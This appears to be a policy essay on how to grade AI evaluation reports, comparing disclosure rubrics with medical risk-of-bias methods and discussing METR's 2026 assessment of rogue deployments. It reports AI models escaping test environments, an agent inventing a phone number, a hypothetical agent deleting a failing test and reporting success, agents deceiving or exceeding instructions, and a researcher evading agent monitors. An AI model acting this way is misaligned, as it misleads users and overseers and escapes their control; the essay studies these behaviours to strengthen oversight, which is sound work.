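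Auditors may soon check more reports. An Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Most readers will see only the summaries and will have to judge them much as they now judge system cards.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published by the think tank Brookings in September 2026, examines how to make sure that outside evaluations produce useful results. Leading companies had by then committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. An evaluator with that access still has to choose a test that bears on the safety claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside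 the specific settings of the test.

The evidence is also weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, because it may then behave better during the test. A report could document every prompt and setting in such a test and still mislead readers about how the model behaves in real use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access to the model, including its internal workings.

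But evaluators can do little without access. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

### Writing to the rubric

A published rubric gives developers a reason to improve their reports, but also to improve only the wording. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, describe the same problem with AI leaderboards, where researchers tune models to the test and the scores stop measuring real ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it.

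At present, a complete report is probably some evidence of a careful evaluation, because careful testers have more to disclose. Suppose that half of all evaluations are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones come with a complete report. Then 73% of complete reports come from careful evaluations. If careless developers learn the rubric and 75% of them write complete reports, that share falls to 52%, so a high grade is almost no evidence that the evaluation was careful.

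LLM graders would make this easier, because a developer could cheaply grade 50 drafts of one report and publish the one with the highest grade. If the lowest-rated domain sets the overall rating, a developer could also raise that rating by omitting its weakest evaluation.

Some criteria are harder to satisfy with words alone. A developer asked to state the number of attempts must give the real number or lie, while a paragraph of generalities can satisfy a criterion such as "discusses limitations". Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming and warn that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. One option is to keep a few criteria secret until after the grading, but this would make it harder for readers to check that the rubric is fair.

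### The case for disclosure anyway

Developers who write their reports to satisfy a disclosure rubric still disclose information. In the example above, the careless developers who completed their reports had to reveal how few attempts they allowed. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that interpretation depends first on knowing what the evaluators did, how they did it and what they found. The 2025 critique was possible only because companies had published information about their evaluations. If Anthropic had not reported its RE-Bench scores, nobody could have compared them with METR's.

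This is a good reason to grade completeness, provided that people read the reports and developers respond. Evidence on whether developers respond is discouraging. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or crediting the evaluator. The findings are also about models rather than flaws in developers' reports, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers respond when someone criticises a report.

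### How medicine tested its ratings

A rating of "high risk of bias" is a prediction that a result may be distorted, and medical researchers have tested whether such predictions hold on average. In what are called meta-epidemiological studies, they collect many meta-analyses and, within each one, compare the trials that reviewers rated at low risk with the others. The trials in a meta-analysis all study roughly the same treatment, so if the ratings were unrelated to bias, both groups should show about the same benefit.

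The usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means that a bad outcome, such as death, was less likely with the treatment. If the odds ratio is 0.80 in the low-risk trials and 0.73 in the others, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.73/0.80, or about 0.91. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the trials with worse ratings reported a larger benefit.

*A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials* (Savovic, Turner and colleagues, 2015) found the same ratio, 0.91, for trials whose random sequence was at high or unclear risk of bias. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, was 0.86 to 0.98. The study used 2,815 trials from 256 meta-analyses. The full paper, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), covers 2,443 trials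 from 228 meta-analyses and concludes that inadequate randomisation and lack of blinding may both exaggerate benefits.

Earlier work by Savović's team had found similar effects. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* gives the exaggeration as 11% for poor or unclear sequence generation, 7% for concealment of assignments and 13% for blinding. The exaggeration was not statistically significant for deaths and other objective outcomes.

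The evidence is much weaker for other flaws. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe earlier findings on blinding as inconsistent. The nutrition study linked missing outcome data to exaggerated effects, but Savović's team had found little sign of such a link. Page and colleagues reviewed 24 meta-epidemiological studies in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, and none had tested the effect of faulty measurement instruments or selective reporting of results, both of which RoB 2 covers.

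These studies provide only limited evidence about RoB 2. Savović and colleagues used ratings made with the older Cochrane tool, and tested single domains instead of an overall rating. They also grouped "high" and "unclear" ratings together, so we can't tell from the ratio of 0.91 whether the cause was bad randomisation or bad reporting, the distinction that matters most for AI reports. They note that reviewers probably applied inconsistent criteria. Random errors of that kind would mix good and bad trials together and make the measured difference smaller.

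### A matching test for AI evaluations

The equivalent question for AI is whether later tests overturn low-graded evaluations more often than high-graded ones. A fair study would need these steps:

1. Choose a set of evaluations in which developers concluded that a model lacked some ability.
2. Have graders rate each report before anyone knows the result of a new test.
3. Have independent testers repeat a random selection, with the same model and better elicitation.
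4. Define "overturned" in advance, for example as a new score above the developer's own threshold.
5. Compare how often this happened at each grade.

Random selection matters because people tend to retest evaluations that already look suspicious. Stein-Perlman's three examples are retests of this kind, so they show that large changes happen, but not how often they do. The testers would also need the original model and questions, and many questions are private. The evaluations they could not repeat might be the ones with the lowest grades for disclosure.

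Step 4 is also difficult, because no one can show that a developer crossed a threshold it never stated. The researchers could measure the change in score instead, but a change from 0.15 to 0.72 may be harmless on one test and alarming on another.

The study would have to be fairly large. If new tests overturned 40% of low-graded evaluations and 20% of high-graded ones, the study would need about 80 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Several evaluations from one system card would provide less evidence than the same number from different teams, because one team probably made the same mistakes in all of them. But the effects in AI may be much larger than in medicine. If DeepMind's scores were success rates, the change from 0.15 to 0.72 would multiply the odds of success by almost 15, although that is an extreme case and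 the medical figures are averages.

The 449 reports that Casper and his colleagues collected are a natural place to look for second tests of the same model, but their study tracked companies' responses and did not grade the reports or test whether grades predict errors. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run each new model with both the company's own tools and a standard set-up, and publish both scores. This would provide a second result for every evaluation, including those nobody had doubted.

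## Where do overall ratings mislead for open-ended evaluations?

"Open-ended" has two meanings in AI evaluation. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses the term for test questions with many acceptable answers, such as "How would you find out why this cell culture died?" An ordinary rubric suits these questions fairly well, because testers can count them, also give them to human experts, and report how much the markers agreed.

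In an open-ended investigation, there are no fixed questions, and investigators decide what to try next from what they have just found. Examples are expert red-teaming, transcript review (reading records of what a model did) and alignment audits, in which investigators look for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The guide excludes red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies and "open-world evaluations". *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for studies in which researchers give an AI agent a long, realistic task and then closely examine what it did.

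No single score would convey everything that happened in Kapoor and colleagues' own example. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish a simple iPhone app in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but the researchers blame the agent for only one of these, when it lost track of login details they had given it. They also found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form.

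### Five problems with the usual rubrics

The problems below are inferred from how rubrics work. No published study seems to have tested for them by grading a set of red-teaming reports.

Some domains assume a fixed test set or a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues did not design STREAM for red-teaming, and its criteria cover the number of questions, the answer key and the human participants. The app experiment had one task and no answer key. Under STREAM, a report without a human baseline can instead explain why it has none and give another comparison. An investigator who has caught a model lying about its work could easily explain why it doesn't matter how often people do the same, but there may be no other comparison worth making.

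Many rubrics also reward testers for keeping to a plan. RoB 2, for example, has a domain on whether researchers picked the best-looking of several results. But a red-teamer who abandons the plan to follow up a strange reply is doing the job properly. For automated tests, the International Network lets testers change their prompts as they learn, if they record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also tune the prompts on different questions from those used for the reported score. Red-teamers could similarly search freely, record the conditions in which a behaviour appeared, and then try those conditions in new scenarios.

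One genuine transcript shows that a model can do something, no matter how the investigators found the transcript. But a few transcripts picked out after a long search are a biased sample, so a report that uses them to claim that the model usually behaves that way deserves a lower grade.

The worst-domain rule makes both problems more serious. If every open-ended investigation gets the lowest grade for baselines, every one also gets the lowest overall rating. A three-week expert audit would get the same rating as an afternoon of casual prompting. For a related reason, Rezaee declined to reuse Cochrane's tools, which assume a treatment with an effect. Marking the baselines domain "not applicable" prevents the automatic lowest rating, but only if no other domain assumes a fixed test.

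A fourth problem is that rubrics usually cover the tests someone ran and have no domain for what nobody tested. STREAM requires developers to name the threat each test addresses, so a careful reader can work out some of the gaps, but no criterion requires developers to list them. Investigators can also overlook things in material they already have. Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no analysis is guaranteed to find everything of interest. They checked on their own agent every day but didn't notice the invented phone number until later.

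A search that finds no misbehaviour can still miss a lot. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its sessions and investigators read n sessions chosen at random, the probability that they see no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if the model misbehaves once in 1,000 sessions and they read 300, they have a 74% chance of seeing none. If they do see none, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean thousands of sessions a day for a popular model. Red-teamers look where they expect trouble instead of choosing sessions at random, so they will probably find more than the formula suggests, but nobody can calculate how much they missed.

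The fifth problem is that one investigation can lead to several claims, and the same evidence may be strong for one and weak for another. The app experiment is good evidence that an agent can publish an app with very little help. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, a single success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, and a few runs can't show that one model is better than another. A single rating for their report would be wrong about at least one of these claims.

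### Positive and negative findings

It usually takes much more evidence to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities:

- The testers thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- A model that fails the test would also fail at the real task. If there is another route to the harm that doesn't need the tested skill, a low score is no reassurance.
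- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, given enough expertise. They currently see no clear way to justify the assumptions about the test and elicitation for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might find routes that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

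A positive finding doesn't need any of the three. The behaviour must have happened under conditions the report describes, and the testers must not have told the model to do it. Poor elicitation can't undermine the finding, because better elicitation would not remove the behaviour from the transcript. Someone could still misread the transcript, for instance by mistaking a misunderstood instruction for deceit.

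A test score can also be better evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, provided that the elicitation was good. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate one of their criteria with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so the invented developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. The developer treats a score of 60% or more as only minor evidence that the model has that ability, and as a reason to run further tests.

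### Two reports, rated by domain and by claim

Suppose graders receive two hypothetical reports. In report A, a developer gives a model 400 questions about security flaws in software. The model scores 34%, and a group of security professionals scores 61%. The testers use one prompt and no tools, and allow one attempt per question. The developer concludes that the model cannot break into a company's network without human help.

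In report B, two experts spend three weeks probing a coding agent. They conclude that it can delete a failing test and tell the user that everything passed. The report includes six full transcripts. The experts rerun each task from the same starting point, and the agent repeats the behavior every time.

The graders use a six-domain rubric designed for benchmarks, with scores from 0 (poor) to 2 (good):

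| Domain | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a stated threat | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed test set | 2 | 0 |
| Adherence to a plan | 2 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 1 | 2 |
| Baselines | 2 | 0 |
| Marking or interpretation of the responses | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Worst domain | 1 | 0 |

Report A comes first under either aggregation rule. If the graders mark the three unsuitable domains "not applicable" for report B, its mean rises to 2.00 and it overtakes report A. This change is fairer to report B, but it leaves report A's mean at 1.83 even though report A's conclusion depends most on its weakest domain.

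The alternative is to list each claim, ask what it depends on, and rate the evidence for that claim alone. The table includes one claim that the experts in report B did not make but a reader might infer.

| Claim | What it depends on | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: in this set-up, the model scored 34% and the professionals scored 61% | The questions, the marking and the baseline | High |
| A: the model is unable to break into a company's network without help | Elicitation, and whether a break-in requires the tested skills | Low |
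| B: the agent can delete a failing test and report success | Genuine transcripts, realistic tasks, and no instruction to do it | High |
| B: the agent often does this in ordinary use (not claimed) | A representative sample of ordinary sessions | Very low |

The ranking of the two conclusions is now reversed. Most of report A's good scores support its first claim, about the scores in this set-up, but the developer would base a release decision on the second. Rating each result separately, as RoB 2 does, would not be enough to reveal this, because the 34% result is sound and the low confidence applies to the claim the developer based on it.

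Rating by domain can also lead testers to make the wrong improvements. If the experts added a good human baseline to report B, its mean would rise from 1.00 to 1.33, even though its claim would be no more certain. If the developer of report A gave the model tools and fifty attempts per question, the report's mean could rise by only 0.17, even though that change is the most likely to support or overturn its conclusion.

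The example is designed to produce a reversal, so it shows that one can happen but not how often it does. The claim ratings are also judgements, and a stricter grader might rate report B's claim "moderate" if the tasks looked artificial.

### METR's risk assessment of early 2026

A real report shows how several kinds of claim can depend on one body of evidence. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. It had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the exercise, the main concern was a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR reached three conclusions:

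| Conclusion | Type | Evidence that bears on it | What a grader should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment | Positive | Challenge tasks, and incidents in which agents deceived people or exceeded their instructions | Whether the incidents are genuine and the tasks realistic |
| They could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority | Negative | Weaker performance on tasks that require stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent; tests of monitoring | Elicitation, and the approaches nobody tried |
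| More robust rogue deployments will become substantially more plausible in the coming months | Forecast | The rapid growth of the agents' abilities | The method of forecasting, and later events |

METR arranges its evidence under capabilities, alignment and monitoring, not under the three conclusions, so the third column is an interpretation.

The positive conclusion contains two claims, one about ability and one about motive. For ability, METR could draw on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used their agents. The evidence on motive is more mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A grader might therefore be more confident about ability than about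 motive, and a single rating for the sentence would hide that difference.

The negative conclusion needs the most support. It would be wrong if the agents were better at stealth than METR's tasks showed, or if they could have hidden a deployment in a way METR did not consider. METR writes that its breadth of analysis and depth of access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Access is therefore part of the evidence for the claim, but STREAM has no criterion for it.

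Under STREAM, a report would earn credit simply for including a forecast. Barnett and Thiergart set a much higher standard for forecasts that developers use to argue that future models will be safe. Evaluators would have to track everything that makes models more capable and show that they can make accurate predictions from it, ideally with a track record, which they did not have in 2024. METR's forecast is a warning, so it probably needs less proof, but "substantially more plausible" and "coming months" are too vague for anyone to score it unambiguously afterwards.

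The access and integrity domains in Audit Cards fit METR's exercise best among the domains in existing rubrics. Both have plenty to cover, because four companies gave METR access to internal models, and METR says it did the exercise without pay, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens for its work. Threat relevance also applies to the whole exercise. Domains on test sets and baselines fit only the benchmarks. A domain on agreement between markers would fit the incidents, because METR rated each one on scales of overreach and deceptiveness. STREAM has no suitable criterion for private reports from companies, or for what METR calls noteworthy absences of evidence.

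One part of METR's work on monitoring supports both a positive and a negative finding. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and, acting in place of an AI model, tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, and a few successes are enough to establish that positive finding. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored their notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, because they have to reason in readable text when a task is hard. This negative finding depends on whether a model could do the necessary planning without writing it down. METR tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, so someone grading the claim would want to see those results as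 well as the researcher's account.

METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, combines even more varied evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The first claim is a statistical estimate, the second is self-reported, and the third reports an absence of evidence, so an average of their three ratings would not describe any of them.

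### Alternatives and their costs

One option is a separate rubric for each type of evaluation. The recommendations of Kapoor and colleagues could serve as a draft rubric for long agent tasks. They want testers to state which ability they are measuring and which claims a success would support, record every human intervention, publish and analyse the logs, monitor the agent in real time, rehearse the test, and report what it cost. For red-teaming, the hours spent and the approaches tried would be more useful than the cost in dollars. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation in their survey lacked a defined ability, documented interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and performance. This suggests that graders using a rubric would find differences worth reporting, but Kapoor and colleagues have not tested whether graders would agree on the answers.

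Graders can also find it hard to tell which rubric applies. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of long work tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the results and an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades them. METR's exercise included benchmarks, red-teaming and a review of incidents, so it would need at least three rubrics. Grades from different rubrics would not be comparable, and a developer that could choose its rubric would probably choose the easiest.

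Rating each claim avoids having to classify the whole report, but someone has to decide what the claims are. If the developer decides, it can word them narrowly and get high ratings. For instance, report A's developer could claim only that the model scored 34%, and leave readers to infer that it is harmless. Graders should therefore always rate the claims on which the release decision depends, even if the report only implies them. They may still disagree about what those claims are, and nobody seems to have measured how often. The nearest evidence is from medicine. Minozzi and her co-authors looked at reviews with more than one primary outcome, and most of those they could check did not rate each result separately, although RoB 2 requires it.

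A domain profile shows a rating for each domain and no overall grade, like the charts that McCaslin and colleagues suggest for STREAM. It takes little extra work, because graders have to produce the domain ratings anyway, and it would stop one weak domain from hiding five strong ones. It wouldn't solve the problem of domains that don't fit a report, because report B's profile would still have three zeros and many readers would count them. It also wouldn't show that elicitation matters more than baselines for report A's conclusion, which is the judgement readers most need help with.

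GRADE-CERQual, a method from health research, was designed for qualitative evidence, such as interviews with patients. Reviewers use it to rate their confidence in each finding of a review separately. They start at "high" and go down to "moderate", "low" or "very low" if they have serious concerns about any of four components. These could apply to report B as follows:

| Component | What reviewers judge | Question for report B |
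|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Problems in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Did the experts' prompts hint that the agent should hide the failure? |
| Coherence | How well the finding fits the data, including data that point the other way | Is there a simpler explanation, such as an instruction to remove outdated tests? |
| Adequacy of data | How rich the data are, and how much there is | Do six full transcripts show enough of what the agent did and why? |
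| Relevance | How closely the setting matches the one in question | Were these tasks like the ones that users give the agent? |

Under GRADE-CERQual, a missing baseline is not in itself a reason to lower the rating. Six detailed transcripts could be adequate support for the claim that the agent can hide a failed test, but not for the claim that it often does. GRADE-CERQual therefore fits report B better than any of the rubrics for benchmarks.

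The method also has drawbacks. It is meant for findings that draw on several studies, while report B is a single investigation. It sets no numerical cut-offs, so graders have to explain each judgement in words, and two graders could reasonably differ. Graders would consider places that nobody searched only indirectly, under adequacy or relevance. Its use in health research doesn't prove that it works for AI evaluation reports, where it seems to be untried.

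These four judgements might also be harder for an LLM grader than yes-or-no criteria. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model rate one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. Its ratings captured broad differences between the systems that wrote the interpretations, but diverged from human ratings on nuanced or non-literal passages.

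Written expert review uses no ratings. A reviewer can instead follow the developer's argument, identify its weakest step and explain how much that weakness matters. To review Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR (2025) used an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal review by one of Anthropic's teams, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

But expert review is slow and depends on access. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. Most developers' reports will not get this kind of review soon. Also, when a review doesn't mention a topic, readers can't tell whether the reviewer found no problem or forgot to consider it. A short list of questions that every reviewer must answer would help with this, without requiring a grade.

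### The case for an overall rating

The best argument for overall ratings is that readers will summarise a report even if graders don't. A minister or journalist with an hour to spare can't weigh four components for each of nine claims, and without a rating may rely on the developer's press release or the most striking number. A grader who has read the whole report could probably summarise it better.

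News coverage of METR's November investigation shows how qualifications can get lost when readers summarise a report. The Indian Express headed one of its key takeaways "Pace of progress has doubled", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and had a wide margin of error. Scripps News explains the limit to such tasks further down, and adds that Anthropic's redactions and disagreements within METR's team limited how precisely METR could report the estimate. Both articles are fair, but someone who read only those lines would have missed the qualifications. This is one case, but an overall grade for METR's report would not have supplied them.

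An official grade can also do more harm than a rough impression, because people trust it more and may not look further. If graders used the six-domain rubric above, readers could reasonably think that report A's reassuring conclusion was better supported than report B's warning.

One compromise is to keep a single rating but tie it to a decision. The graders would list the claims that must be true for the decision to be sound, rate each one, and publish the lowest rating with its claim. A summary of report A would read: "Low confidence that the model cannot break into a company's network, because the testers gave it one attempt and no tools." This applies the worst-domain rule to claims instead of domains. It avoids penalising a report for lacking something its claims don't depend on, but it is just as sensitive to a single grading error.

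A fairly cheap experiment could test whether any of these formats helps readers. Researchers could give several groups of policy staff the same reports, and give each group either an overall grade, a domain profile, ratings per claim or no ratings. They would ask each group which conclusions it would rely on, and compare the answers with those of experts who had studied the reports in full. If people with an overall grade agreed with the experts more than people with no ratings did, that would support the main defence of overall ratings, even if people with ratings per claim agreed with them more still.
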